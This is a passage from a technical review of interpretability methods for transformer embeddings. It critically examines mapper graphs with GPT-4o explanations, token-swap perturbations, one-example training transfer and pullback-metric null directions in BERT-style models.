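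Suppose GPT-4o explains a node by saying that its words occur in financial contexts. If that is why the words cluster, then moving one of the node's sentences to a medical context should move the embedding out of the node. The system never tries this, because its edits are meant to be minor and it discards any variant that strays too far from the node. The remaining sentences mean nearly the same as the originals and have similar embeddings, so GPT-4o should describe them in much the same way whether or not finance is the reason for the cluster.

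The filter makes sense because an explanation of a node should apply to sentences that belong there. But we could learn more about what the node depends on from the discarded variants. Yan and colleagues leave small edits that cause large shifts to future work.

Keeping the focus word fixed causes a similar problem. Many nodes contain a single word or a few related ones. If GPT-4o describes a node as a group of possessive pronouns, the description will fit every edited variant because the pronouns don't change. The score can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of its surroundings.

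GPT-4o also writes the variants and both explanations. Because the explanations share a prompt, a length limit and GPT-4o's usual phrasing, even explanations of unrelated nodes would probably be fairly similar. Yan and colleagues don't report how similar, so it is hard to say whether 0.8 is a good score.

An invented example shows how little a high score may mean. One of the two datasets comes from the CIA World Factbook, a reference work with short factual entries on countries. Imagine these two explanations of a node:

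- **Original sentences:** "The words describe economic and social conditions in countries. They appear in factual sentences with a neutral tone, often alongside figures or place names."
- **Edited sentences:** "The words convey the social and economic circumstances of countries. They occur in neutral, factual sentences, frequently with numbers or the names of places."

Nearly every phrase in one explanation has a counterpart in the other, so the score should be high. But both explanations would fit most nodes in the graph, because most of the Factbook reads like that.

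Explanations can even contradict each other and still look similar. Suppose one comparison says component A is about island countries and component B is about mainland countries, while another uses the same words but swaps A and B. A measure that only counted words would give them a perfect score. MiniLM takes word order into account, but it would probably still rate them as similar because they share a topic and vocabulary.

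A specific explanation may score worse than a vague one, because the edits can change any examples it quotes from the sentences, and the prompt asks for such examples. One of the experts in the later study complained that most of the keywords on the graph were identical. This could be because the system favours vague explanations, or because the text of the Factbook is repetitive.

Yan and colleagues also implemented BERTScore as an alternative to MiniLM. It matches each token of one text with the most similar token of the other, using embeddings from RoBERTa-large. This may pick up small differences in wording that a single vector per text obscures. But the two invented explanations above would also score well on BERTScore, because it compares the same two texts. They do not test either measure against human judgments of the explanations.

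### Trajectories

A path exists only between nodes that the graph connects. To trace a trajectory between separate components, the user picks a sentence in each, and GPT-4o writes intermediate sentences that turn one into the other, changing one word at a time where possible. The model under study embeds the focus word in each sentence. The system then finds the nearest original embedding within the clustering distance ε and in the same interval of vector length, and places the sentence on that embedding's node or edge. The trajectory joins these nodes and edges in order. For 20 random pairs of nodes, GPT-4o wrote an average of 9.3 intermediate sentences per pair.

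In the main example, the focus word is "about" in layer 12 of a BERT model fine-tuned to label prepositions by role. Three roles of "about" form separate components: Approximator (roughly), Topic (concerning) and Stimulus (the cause of a feeling or thought). GPT-4o wrote 13 intermediate sentences between two of the nodes. The embedding moved from the Approximator component to the Topic component when "20 minutes" changed to "the car repair", and then to the Stimulus component when "some thoughts" changed to "doubts".

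This is more informative than a consistency score because a change to the sentence coincided with a jump between components. But each of the two jumps followed a change of more than one word, so the example doesn't isolate a single cause. The model had also been trained to distinguish these roles, so an effect on its last layer is unsurprising.

Trajectories have no consistency score. A trajectory already consists of perturbed sentences, and many sequences of edits can connect the same two nodes, so Yan and colleagues saw no simple way to check one automatically. Users have to read the sentences and see where each one landed. In the preprint, Yan and colleagues suggested generating several trajectories between the same nodes and measuring how well they agree, but they still describe trajectories as exploratory in the 2026 version.

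Checking by eye can still refute an explanation, as it did in the preprint. Yan and colleagues examined the word "until" in layer 12, where uses labeled "EndTime" formed two components. GPT-4o wrote 13 intermediate sentences, and the embedding crossed from one component to the other between sentences 8 and 9. According to GPT-4o, the two sides differed in their use of precise times. But sentences 9 and 10, just after the crossing, also contained precise times, so Yan and colleagues rejected this explanation. They noticed that "until" came early in sentences 1 to 8 and late in the rest, and suggested that word position might matter.

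The 2026 supplement uses eight new intermediate sentences between what seems to be the same pair of components. This time the crossing coincided with the phrase "have to". The two trajectories therefore suggest different causes, which neither study tests separately. One could do so by moving "until" to a later position without adding "have to", and then adding "have to" without moving "until".

Users can also insert sentences where a step is too large and delete ones that seem to contribute little. Yan and colleagues did this for "until", where one step had turned "We waited" into "We decided we would wait". Smaller steps make it easier to see which edit matters, but free editing also lets users change a trajectory until it matches what they expected.

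### "Since" and the possessive pronouns

The other studies of the fine-tuned BERT use the same 4,282 labelled words, which are mostly prepositions but include possessives such as "my". One follows "since" through the layers. In layer 1, uses with different labels were mixed in the same nodes. In layer 6, the uses formed a path from causal ones, as in "since it was raining", to temporal ones, as in "since Monday". In layer 12, "since" was split among three components, each also containing other words with the same label.

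GPT-4o explained the layer 6 path as a shift from temporal to causal and conditional uses, with a consistency score of 0.8. Yan and colleagues describe and draw the same path as running from causal to temporal. The two accounts are compatible because the path has no inherent direction, so it is misleading to say that usage "evolves" along it.

GPT-4o identified the same distinction as the annotators without access to the role labels. A trajectory between the two ends of the path also supports this distinction. "Since" was causal in the trajectory's first nine sentences and temporal in the last two, and the switch coincided with a move from a mixed node to a purely temporal one.

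It is less clear what the path shows about BERT. Like TopoBERT's chains, the path may partly reflect differences in vector length, here between causal and temporal "since". The separation in layer 12 is also less surprising given that the model had been trained on the labels of these same words. Layer 6 is more interesting because the training objective doesn't act on it directly.

Yan and colleagues compared three visualizations of six possessive pronouns in layer 4. A PCA plot mixed "my", "your" and "our" on the left and "her", "his" and "their" on the right. A UMAP plot split the six words into five largely separate clusters. The mapper graph kept them in a single component, which branched into separate nodes for each word. Rair and colleagues had found the opposite contrast for offensive tweets, so neither method always joins or always splits the data.

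GPT-4o's explanation for the node where "my", "your" and "our" begin to separate was that the words are possessive pronouns that express a relationship to a noun. This is correct, as Yan and colleagues say, but it is equally true of "her", "his" and "their". The two groups in the PCA plot differ in grammatical person, because "my", "our" and "your" are first and second person and the others are third. The explanation omits this difference and gives no reason why the component branches at that node.

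The supplement also shows how much the explanations depend on the graph's settings. Yan and colleagues drew the graph for layer 12 of the fine-tuned model with 20, 50 and 80 intervals. At 20, the labels SocialRel (social relations), Originator and Agent shared one component. At 50, Originator had separated from the others, and at 80 all three were almost completely separate. GPT-4o's explanations of the highlighted components also changed, emphasizing first "with" and origin, then social relations, then ownership. This is reasonable, since the components contained different words. But the consistency score is computed by editing the sentences without changing the graph, so an explanation can score well even if the component it describes would vanish at another setting.

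Some explanations lead to testable predictions. In layer 12, a path of uses of "to" ran from the label "Goal" to "Organization", and GPT-4o described a narrowing from varied contexts to education and academic institutions (score 0.86). Yan and colleagues suggest that the model may confuse the two labels in educational contexts, and they recommend adding such examples to the training data. If this reduced the mistakes, it would support the explanation far better than the score does.

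### BERT-base against ModernBERT

Yan and colleagues compared two models that had not been fine-tuned on these labels, using 2,252 sentences from the CIA World Factbook. They kept the 27,504 occurrences of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs and charted them in all 12 layers of BERT-base and all 22 of ModernBERT. They built the graphs with 50 intervals and 30 per cent overlap, and set minPts to 5 and ε to the median distance from a point to its fifth-nearest neighbour. Only about half the points then have five neighbours within ε, so DBSCAN may discard many of the others as noise.

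In the last layer, BERT-base formed several medium-sized components, one of which held "economic", "economy" and "GDP". ModernBERT formed a few medium-sized components and one large one, in which "economy" and "GDP" appeared with broader words such as "tourism" and "agriculture". Yan and colleagues suggest that ModernBERT may relate words across subjects more, while BERT-base keeps finer distinctions.

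The evidence for this is weak. The number and size of components depend on how densely the embeddings are packed, and setting ε from the median distance doesn't make two differently shaped clouds comparable. BERT's rogue coordinates could also affect the components. To support the claim, the difference would have to persist over a range of settings and after standardizing the embeddings.

Some patterns were similar in both models. Each split "government" into a component about public finances and another about politics. Words with a common root, such as "grow", "grew" and "growth", started in separate places and gradually merged in later layers. Uses of the same word as different parts of speech did the same.

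The noun "world" and the "World" of "World War" were clearly separate in layer 1 of both models. By BERT's last layer, the name was grouped with "war" and "II" in a component about the world wars. The account of ModernBERT is confusing because Yan and colleagues report a path from noun to name in layer 22, but also report that the name is an outlier in the final layer, which should be layer 22.

In the middle layers, BERT-base had more small, coherent groups than ModernBERT. Yan and colleagues found compound adjectives such as "five-year" and "non-EU" grouped together in layer 3, and month names in layer 6. They say the lack of such groups in ModernBERT may mean that it stores information in a more dispersed way. That could be true, but when a large component is read as integration and a missing one as dispersion, almost any graph will fit some account of the model.

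All the models in the study are encoders like BERT, which use the words on both sides of a token to compute its embedding. Yan and colleagues leave decoders, such as GPT and Llama models, for future work because the perturbations would need to change. In a decoder, editing the words after the focus word doesn't affect its embedding, so such an edit can't help explain why the word belongs in its node. Although its title mentions large language models, *Explainable Mapper* has so far covered only small encoders, a different type of model from those behind today's chatbots.

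### Six experts and 26 explanations

Yan and colleagues tested the system with one master's student, three PhD students and two postdoctoral researchers in computational linguistics, machine learning and related fields. All were used to working with contextual embeddings, but none had used mapper. In 90-minute sessions, the experts received a short tutorial on the BERT-base graphs of the Factbook, explored for 10 minutes, and spent 20 minutes interpreting elements while thinking aloud. They saw only an example of trajectories, which had proved too hard to use under time pressure in a pilot.

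The sessions produced 26 episodes in which an expert used the agents to interpret something in the graph. The experts confirmed 19 of the explanations, rejected 3 and remained undecided about 2. In the other 2 episodes they gave no explicit verdict.

Yan and colleagues also recorded what each expert expected before reading the explanation. They give totals of 7 concrete hypotheses, 7 general ones and 13 cases with none, which add up to 27. Their list of individual episodes has 12 without a hypothesis, and it allows a comparison that they do not make themselves:

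| Expert's hypothesis before reading | Episodes | Confirmed | Rejected | Undecided | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| General | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 12 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Experts with a concrete hypothesis rejected two of seven explanations, while the rest rejected one of nineteen. People are plausibly more critical after working out their own answer, but these numbers are very small. If three rejections were spread at random over the 26 episodes, at least two would fall among those seven about 17 per cent of the time.

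The 19 confirmations mean that an expert found the explanation plausible after looking at the sentences. For instance, one expert could not interpret a node that contained "continue", "remain" and "account". GPT-4o described the words as verbs in an economic context that express ongoing states. The expert checked the sentences, saw that the explanation of the edited sentences was similar, and concluded that the node represents continuity. The expert may be right, but "economic context" fits a large part of the Factbook, and someone without an interpretation of their own is easily persuaded by a fluent suggestion.

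The study had no control to show how easily the experts would confirm a wrong explanation. Yan and colleagues could have mixed in explanations that GPT-4o had written for other nodes and counted how many the experts confirmed. If the experts had accepted nearly as many of these, the 19 confirmations would be very little evidence that the explanations fit their nodes.

The experts did find the system useful for getting through long lists of sentences, especially for paths, where changes are hard to track by hand. But explanations of paths were also hard to check. One expert stayed undecided about a long path because she would have had to visit every node to look for evidence, and she asked for links from each phrase of the explanation to the sentences that support it. Others found the explanations wordy or generic.

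### The "resource" episode

The highest score Yan and colleagues mention among their examples is 0.92, for an explanation that the expert rejected. He had searched for the word "resource" in layer 10 and found two components. After reading the sentences carefully, he hypothesized that one component was about island countries and the other about mainland countries. He then asked for a comparison.

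GPT-4o described the first component as focusing on "abundance or lack" and the second on "scarcity". The expert objected that lack and scarcity are almost the same and said he wouldn't know how to interpret the difference. He also said that the high score did not capture the quality of the explanation and could be misleading.

He was puzzled that his own idea had not come up, so he reread the sentences. Several in the second component were also about island countries, which he had not noticed before. He concluded that the cluster was less clean than he had thought.

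Yan and colleagues present this as an example of the agent helping an expert recalibrate his hypothesis. It did help, in that he probably would not have reread the sentences otherwise. But GPT-4o's explanation had not mentioned islands, and he found his mistake in the data. Any explanation that disagreed with his, good or bad, might have had the same effect.

GPT-4o wrote a similar text when it compared slightly edited versions of the same sentences. The score measures that similarity, so 0.92 is not a malfunction. Both texts could contain the same empty distinction between lack and scarcity without lowering the score.

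Several experts still liked having the score. One wanted to know what a good score looks like, and another said she would skip any explanation with a very low score. That is sensible, since an explanation that changes when a few words change is probably not worth much. But it is still an assumption, because Yan and colleagues don't report how the scores of the 19 confirmed explanations compared with those of the 3 the experts rejected.

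## Swapping one token and training on one example

*Explainable Mapper* edits sentences to check explanations written by GPT-4o. Two smaller experiments measure the effect of a minimal change directly, with no explanation to check. Conti and colleagues replace one token and record how far the embeddings move. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, train a model on one misleading example and record which of its other predictions change.

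### Replacing a token by its nearest neighbour

In a text $x$, Conti and colleagues replace a token $t_i$ by its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity in the vocabulary $V$:

$$t_i' = \underset{t \in V,\ t \neq t_i}{\arg\max}\ \cos\big(E(t_i), E(t)\big)$$

This gives a new text $x'$, and the shift is $\|E(x) - E(x')\|$.

*Charting the Embedding Spaces of Transformers with Perturbations, Topology and Manifolds* used a BERT model fine-tuned to classify IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. In each of 500 reviews, it identified the five tokens whose replacement caused the smallest shift, and counted how often each token made the list. It measured the shift with three norms, L2 (the ordinary length), L1 (the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates) and L∞ (the largest change in any coordinate). The counts correlated at 0.99 for every pair of norms. Among the 20 most frequent tokens,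 which account for 90 per cent of the replacements, the rank correlations were 0.92 to 0.96.

Conti and colleagues connect this agreement to a theorem that all norms on a finite-dimensional space are equivalent. But the theorem only guarantees that each norm is at most some fixed multiple of the other, and with 768 coordinates the L1 norm can be up to 768 times the L∞ norm. Shifts can also rank differently under the two norms. For example, (3, 0) is smaller than (2, 2) by L1 (3 against 4) but larger by L∞ (3 against 2). So the agreement is an empirical result, and the counting probably inflates it, because a few tokens that occur in nearly every review can dominate a Pearson correlation.

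The tokens at the top of the list were mostly punctuation marks and numbers. Token frequency also partly explains this. Full stops make up 4.2 per cent of the tokens, while a token found in only one review can make the list for only that review, however small its shift. Conti and colleagues find the result intuitive because changing a comma rarely affects a review's sentiment. That may be true, but they measure the shift at the input, before any layer has computed anything about sentiment.

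A second experiment deals with the counting problem. They scored how common each token is by the logarithm of one plus its frequency, rescaled to between 0 and 1, then divided the scores into ten bins and took 50 sentences from each, or fewer where a bin had too few tokens. They found that rarer tokens shifted more, and suggest that common tokens have closer substitutes and that rare ones carry more of a sentence's meaning.

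### What the shift at the input layer measures

The texts $x$ and $x'$ differ in one position. Everything else is the same at the input, including the vectors that BERT adds for position, so

$$\|E(x) - E(x')\| = \|E(t_i) - E(t_i')\|$$

The shift is the distance between two rows of the input table, so one could get the same numbers without any reviews. The finding about rare words therefore reflects how the table is arranged, and it can't show that rare words matter more to the meaning of a sentence.

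It may not even show that rare tokens lack close substitutes, because the procedure chooses the substitute by cosine similarity but measures the shift by distance. For example, the procedure would replace (1, 0) with (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 1 but is 2 away, even if the vocabulary also contained (0.9, 0.2), which is 0.22 away.

Vector length alone could produce the trend. Two vectors of the same length $\ell$ with cosine $c$ are $\ell\sqrt{2 - 2c}$ apart. At a cosine of 0.8, this distance is 0.63 for vectors of length 1 and 0.95 for vectors of length 1.5. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) and *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) both cite earlier work showing that frequent tokens have shorter vectors than rare ones, the latter for BERT embeddings. So rare tokens could shift more even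 if their neighbours were just as close in direction as those of frequent tokens.

The size of this effect in the IMDb model is unclear. BERT normalizes each vector before the first layer, which removes much of the difference in length, and Conti and colleagues don't specify whether they measured before or after that step. The influence of frequency also varies between models. Bernas and colleagues tracked how far each token's embedding moved from its average position during training. Rare tokens moved farther in Pythia and SmolLM2 (a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency), but in two sizes of EuroBERT, an encoder like BERT, the correlations were only about −0.2 and 0.1. Plotting both the distance and the cosine to the nearest neighbour against token frequency would separate differences in direction from differences in length.

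Even a minimal token swap can be large compared with a continuous change to the input vectors. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the L∞ distance from each of BERT-Tiny's 30,522 token embeddings to its nearest neighbour, with a median of 0.106 and a minimum of 0.030. The paper also studies continuous changes of at most 0.001 to 0.002 per coordinate, so the closest swap is at least 15 times larger.

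### The shift in deeper layers

Beyond the input layer, the rest of the sentence matters. Conti and colleagues took the five least disruptive swaps in each of 500 reviews and measured the L2 distance between the original and perturbed texts at every layer. The mean and variance of this distance grew from layer to layer, except in the last one. They conclude that early layers are more robust and that researchers can use them as proxies when explaining a model.

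Some growth is expected because attention spreads the change to other positions. Suppose one token's vector moves by 1 at the input, and nine tokens' vectors each move by 0.5 in a later layer. The distance over the whole text then grows from 1 to $\sqrt{9 \times 0.25} = 1.5$, even though no single vector moves as far as the first one did. The vectors may also be longer in some layers, and doubling every vector in a layer would double the shift. The distance between two unrelated reviews at each layer would be a useful baseline. If it grew just as fast, the perturbation would not have grown relative to the distance between reviews.

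Even if the growth is real, the conclusion about explanations doesn't follow. A layer that gave the same vectors for every text would be perfectly robust but explain nothing. The input layer preserves the input almost by definition, but an explanation of a classifier has to account for its output. Conti and colleagues don't report how the swaps changed the predictions. If a word's nearest neighbour is its opposite, a small early shift could reverse the prediction. One could test this by finding the layer where the size of the shift best predicts the change in the classifier's output.

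To illustrate the change with depth, they take the vector for "ashamed" at each layer and list the nearest entries in the input table. The word comes from a review whose writer complains that someone "should be ashamed of himself for taking money" for the film.

| Layer | Nearest token embeddings, closest first |
|---|---|
| Input | ashamed, embarrassed, proud, shame, afraid |
| 3 | ashamed, embarrassed, shame, sorry, proud |
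| 6 | ashamed, shame, embarrassed, sorry, embarrassment |
| 8 | ashamed, shame, embarrassed, separator marker, bad |
| 10 | separator marker, ashamed, shame, poor, embarrassed |
| 11 | separator marker, start marker, later, is, and |
| 12 | separator marker, 2005, courses, 1985, productive |

"Proud" drops out of the list in the middle layers, and "bad" and "poor" appear. This might reflect the tone of the review, though one word in one review is weak evidence. In layer 12, the list has nothing to do with shame, and the nearest entry at most positions in the review is "scenery", "planned" or one of the markers.

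Conti and colleagues attribute the odd last layer to fine-tuning on sentiment. A similar example from a BERT-base without fine-tuning suggests that this is only part of the reason. *Continual Learning with Global Alignment* (2022) lists the entries nearest to "prepare" in a sentence about hot air balloons. The start marker is already the nearest in layer 6, and three markers head the list in layer 12. But "preparation" and "readiness" come next, so the vector has kept more of its old neighbours than the one for "ashamed" did. Fine-tuning could account for that difference, or the two words may behave differently.

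### Whether the token is still there

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a word can still be identified from its contextual embedding at layer 12, using BERT-base without sentiment fine-tuning. An embedding counts as identifiable if some function maps it to a point whose nearest neighbour, among the input vectors of the same sentence, is the token's own input vector. The identifiability rate is the share of tokens for which this works.

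Without a mapping, as in the list for "ashamed", the search worked well up to about layer 4 and then got steadily worse. But when Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the hidden vectors back to the input vectors, the search recovered 93 per cent of tokens in the last layer. They trained and tested on different sentences, using 21,723 tokens in all.

A rotation shows how both results can be true. If three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and a layer rotates all three by 90 degrees, the first token's vector moves to (0, 1), so a direct search returns the second token. Reversing the rotation recovers all three. In the same way, a vector can move away from its entry in the input table while keeping the information about which token it came from.

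The 93 per cent figure comes from searching only the tokens of one sentence, 58 on average, rather than the whole vocabulary. The input vectors also include position, which could help the map, although Brunner and colleagues cite evidence that BERT discards much of the positional information after layer 3. A trained map shows that the information is available, but not that BERT uses it.

Conti and colleagues are right that tokens become more mixed. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how sensitive each hidden vector is to each input token. They estimated a token's median contribution to its own vector at 30.6 per cent after the first layer and 10.7 per cent after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the token itself in about 30 per cent of cases. The last layer also stood out in their tests, which they attribute to BERT's original training task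 of predicting whether one passage follows another.

### Training on one example

Rozner and Shain want a test that doesn't depend on choosing a layer or a distance measure. They reason that if a model uses the same internal mechanisms for two sentences, a change learned from one should carry over to the other.

For example, they take the sentence "A duck quacks" and train the model to prefer the word "glam" where "duck" stood. The training lowers the loss $\log p(o) - \log p(a)$, where $o$ is the original word and $a$ the alternative, so "duck" becomes less likely there and "glam" more likely. Training takes one to five small steps and can change every weight in the model. They then measure how the odds have moved in another sentence:

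$$\mathcal{R} = \log\frac{\tilde p(a)}{\tilde p(o)} - \log\frac{p(a)}{p(o)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability before training and $\tilde p$ the probability after it. Suppose that in a sentence about a duck and her ducklings, "duck" falls from 0.20 to 0.10 and "glam" rises from 0.001 to 0.004. The odds of "glam" against "duck" have grown by a factor of 8, so the transfer is $\log 8$, or 2.08. If in a sentence about roast duck, "duck" only falls from 0.20 to 0.19 and "glam" only rises from 0.001 to 0.0011, the transfer is 0.15. This difference would suggest that the model treats the animal and the food differently.

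Rozner and Shain stress that this makes no geometric assumptions. It makes none about activations, but there is some geometry in the weights. For one small step of ordinary gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the transfer from a training example $T$ to a test example $E$ is approximately

$$\mathcal{R} \approx \eta\, \nabla g_E \cdot \nabla g_T$$

where $g$ is the log odds of the alternative and $\nabla g$ lists how $g$ responds to each weight. Transfer is high when the two examples pull the weights in similar directions. Like Euclidean distance, this product depends on length, so an example with a large gradient will tend to respond strongly to any training. The approximation is rough here because Rozner and Shain use a different optimizer and often several steps. But it would fit their observation that in untrained models some sentences responded more than others whatever the training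 example was.

They believe they are the first to define representations by their effect on learning. Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) came close in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*. They trained LSTMs, an older type of language model, on 20 sentences with one kind of structure and measured how much less surprising the models then found 50 others. Surprise fell most for sentences with the same structure, which Prasad and colleagues took as a sign that the models track abstract syntax.

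Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, then got similar results without any syntax. One model only counted sequences of up to four words. In another test, they trained the LSTMs on scrambled sentences. Both showed more transfer within than between sentence types for six of the seven types, though the effects were smaller. Transfer is therefore weak evidence of syntactic representation without controls for shared words and word order.

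### Suffixes, word senses and gaps

Rozner and Shain's first experiment uses the suffix "-er", which turns verbs into nouns ("teacher") and adjectives into comparatives ("taller"). They trained RoBERTa-large to drop the suffix in one sentence, such as by preferring "tall" to "taller", and tested the effect on the other words in a set of 98. Average transfer was 1.73 between words of the same class (noun or comparative), which multiplies the odds by about 5.6, and 0.003 between words of different classes. In a model with random weights, transfer occurred only between words that ended in the same token, regardless of class.

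The paper summarizes such results with the AUC, which is roughly the probability that a random pair from the same class shows more transfer than a random pair from different classes. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation. RoBERTa-large scored 0.889 after normal training and 0.518 with random weights.

Comparatives and nouns also differ in part of speech and in the words around them, such as "than", so this doesn't show that the model represents the suffix itself. When Rozner and Shain trained only towards the word "blue" in every sentence, so that only the context could indicate the class, the AUC was still 0.743. Removing the context gave an AUC of 0.995 for single-token words, so the words alone also indicate the class.

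The second experiment covers 20 nouns with two to five senses each, in 1,606 sentences from Wikipedia. Training again replaced the noun with "glam", and other replacement words gave similar results. For "square" in ModernBERT-large, the AUC was 0.94. Training transferred more between the geometric shape and the town square than between either of them and the company Square. The dataset had mislabelled three sentences with "chair", which made them look like exceptions.

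The third experiment is about sentences with a gap, such as "I know who the man liked", where "who" stands for the missing object of "liked". Linguists debate how much the various constructions with such gaps have in common. Rozner and Shain used a dataset by Boguraev and colleagues that covers seven of these constructions. They trained Pythia 1.4B to continue such a sentence wrongly with "him", then tested it on other constructions with different endings and on matched sentences without a gap, such as "I know that the man liked", where "him" is correct.

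Compared with the untrained model, transfer rose by 1.55 for other gap constructions and by 0.65 for the matched sentences, a difference of 0.90, so some of the transfer isn't specific to gaps. The training otherwise did little damage, and the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose only from 23.58 to 23.60.

An untrained model is a weak control for Kodner and Gupta's objection, because it has not learned even simple word sequences. The matched sentences and intermediate checkpoints address the objection better. After 512 training steps, Pythia showed transfer, but about equally to sentences with and without gaps. A difference between the two became visible only by about step 2,000, which makes the simplest word statistics an unlikely explanation. Testing a model that can only count word sequences on the same sentences would be a more direct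 check.

### Transfer compared with cosine similarity

For the first two experiments, Rozner and Shain calculated the same AUC from the cosine similarity of contextual embeddings, both for the last layer and for the layer that scored best.

| Model | Suffix: transfer | Suffix: cosine, best / last layer | Senses: transfer | Senses: cosine, best / last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-base | 0.837 | 0.912 / 0.772 | 0.829 | 0.755 / 0.738 |
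| ModernBERT-large | 0.857 | 0.883 / 0.722 | 0.871 | 0.801 / 0.769 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.867 | 0.868 / 0.764 | 0.811 | 0.798 / 0.759 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.889 | 0.893 / 0.657 | 0.845 | 0.889 / 0.816 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.737 | 0.908 / 0.727 | 0.692 | 0.713 / 0.693 |

Cosine similarity at the best layer does at least as well on suffixes in every model, and better on senses in two of the five, so distances between activations can reflect real distinctions. But the choice of layer matters. For suffixes in RoBERTa-large, the AUC is 0.893 at the best layer and 0.657 at the last. Finding the best layer requires labels, which a researcher exploring an unknown distinction would not have.

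Transfer has a milder form of this problem. Rozner and Shain call the method unsupervised because the single training example has no label, but they chose the learning rate and number of steps that maximized AUC on separate labelled data. The scores on the two sets were similar, so this tuning probably didn't inflate the results much. The comparison is also uneven because the model sees the target word when they compute cosines but not when they measure transfer.

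Other work gives further reasons not to equate cosine similarity with what a model represents. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosines between BERT embeddings understate how similar people judge frequent words to be. According to *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025), the cosine between different embeddings of a sentence doesn't predict their performance on linguistic tasks, because the relevant information lies in weighted combinations of coordinates.

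Transfer works much less well for words of several tokens. On suffixes, RoBERTa-large scored 0.981 for single-token words but 0.796 for multi-token words, for which the best cosine layer scored 0.917. The reason may be technical. "Merrier" can take several tokens and "merry" only one, so the two versions don't line up token for token, and masked models like RoBERTa give only an approximate probability for a word in several pieces. The model's representations of such words may also be less unified. Rozner and Shain can't yet tell which explanation is right. Since tokenizers mostly split rare words, the method is weakest for these. Conti and colleagues' swaps have a related limit, because replacing one token of a split word changes only part of it.

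A high transfer score shows that a model's learning is sensitive to a distinction, but not how the model encodes it. It doesn't show which layer separates "bass" the guitar from "bass" the singing voice, whether the two senses lie along a line or a curve, or what to change to turn one into the other. Rozner and Shain suggest repeating the training with all but a few layers frozen, which might at least narrow down where the distinction is encoded.

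## Directions in embedding space that leave the output unchanged

Each of Conti and colleagues' token swaps moves an embedding in one direction, towards a neighbouring entry in the vocabulary. An embedding with 768 coordinates can move in far too many directions to try one by one. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, use calculus to estimate how a model's output responds to a small move in any direction. They are especially interested in moves that leave the output unchanged, because these show which differences between inputs don't affect the model's answer.

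### The Jacobian and the pullback metric

Take a model with $n$ input numbers, such as the 768 coordinates of one token embedding, and $q$ outputs, such as the probabilities of three labels. Its Jacobian $J$ is a matrix with one row per output and one column per input number. Each entry is the rate at which one output changes when one input number increases and the others stay fixed. A small step $v$ in the input changes the outputs by about $Jv$, and the squared length of that change is

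$$\|Jv\|^2 = v^\top (J^\top J)\, v$$

The pullback metric $g = J^\top J$ measures a small step in the embedding by how far the output moves. This form of $g$ assumes that the distance between outputs is Euclidean, as in the work of Benfenati and colleagues.

An eigenvector of the matrix $g$ is a direction that $g$ stretches or shrinks without turning, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the scaling factor. A short step along an eigenvector changes the output by about $\sqrt{\lambda}$ times the length of the step. If $\lambda$ is zero, the eigenvector is called a null direction, and any change in the output is much smaller than the step.

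For example, let the model have two inputs and one output, $f(x, y) = \sigma(x + 2y)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. At the origin the output is 0.5 and the slope of $\sigma$ is 0.25, so $J = (0.25,\ 0.5)$ and

$$g = \begin{pmatrix} 0.0625 & 0.125 \\ 0.125 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has eigenvalue 0 in the direction $(2, -1)$ and eigenvalue 0.3125 in the direction $(1, 2)$. The first direction is null because raising $x$ by 2 and lowering $y$ by 1 leaves $x + 2y$ unchanged.

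### Equivalence classes

Following null directions from point to point traces a curve along which the output stays constant. Two inputs belong to the same equivalence class if such a curve connects them. In the example, the class of the origin is the line $x + 2y = 0$. Two inputs with equal outputs can still be in different classes. With $f(x) = x^2$, the inputs 1 and −1 both give 1, but the output changes along every path between them.

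Benfenati and colleagues prove that each class is a smooth manifold. (A later section covers the separate question of whether a vocabulary's tokens lie on a smooth surface.) The proof requires every layer to be smooth and its Jacobian to have full rank, which roughly means that small input changes can move the output in any direction. They argue that transformers meet these requirements because transformer components are smooth functions, but smoothness doesn't guarantee full rank. For example, the function $f(x, y) = x^2 + y^2$ is smooth, but its Jacobian at the origin is $(0, 0)$, so every direction there counts as null even though moving in any of them raises the output.

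### How large the classes are

The probabilities of three labels add up to 1, so any two of them determine the third. A classifier with three labels therefore has at most two independent directions that affect its output. For a single token embedding, that leaves at least 766 of the 768 directions null. If all 20 tokens in a sentence can move, there are 15,360 coordinates, but still at most two independent directions that affect the output.

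Classes this large contain much more than rewordings of one sentence, and texts in the same class need not have similar meanings. A hate speech detector might give a recipe and a weather report the same 98 per cent probability of being neutral. Their embeddings could then be in the same class, or very close to it, although they have little in common beyond being harmless. The classes depend on the probabilities that a particular classifier gives, so a topic classifier built on the same BERT would put the recipe and the weather report in different classes.

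Movement along a null direction leaves the output unchanged but can still change the values in earlier layers, although Benfenati and colleagues describe it in their conference slides as ignored by the network. In the two-input example, the first layer could pass on $x$ and $y$ separately, and the last layer could add them. A move along $(2, -1)$ would then change the hidden values but leave the output at 0.5. Brunner and colleagues found that BERT's last layer keeps enough information to identify most tokens, so a model can hold a lot of information that one classifier never uses.

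If masked-word prediction outputs a probability for each of BERT's roughly 30,000 tokens, it has more outputs than one embedding has coordinates, so counting dimensions no longer guarantees any null directions. Any that exist would have to come from what the model has learned, which would make them more interesting than the 766 that every three-label classifier has.

### The two algorithms

Benfenati and colleagues propose one algorithm for staying in a class and another for leaving it. SiMEC (Singular Metric Equivalence Class) follows null directions. SiMExp (Singular Metric Exploration) follows the others. Both repeat the same steps:

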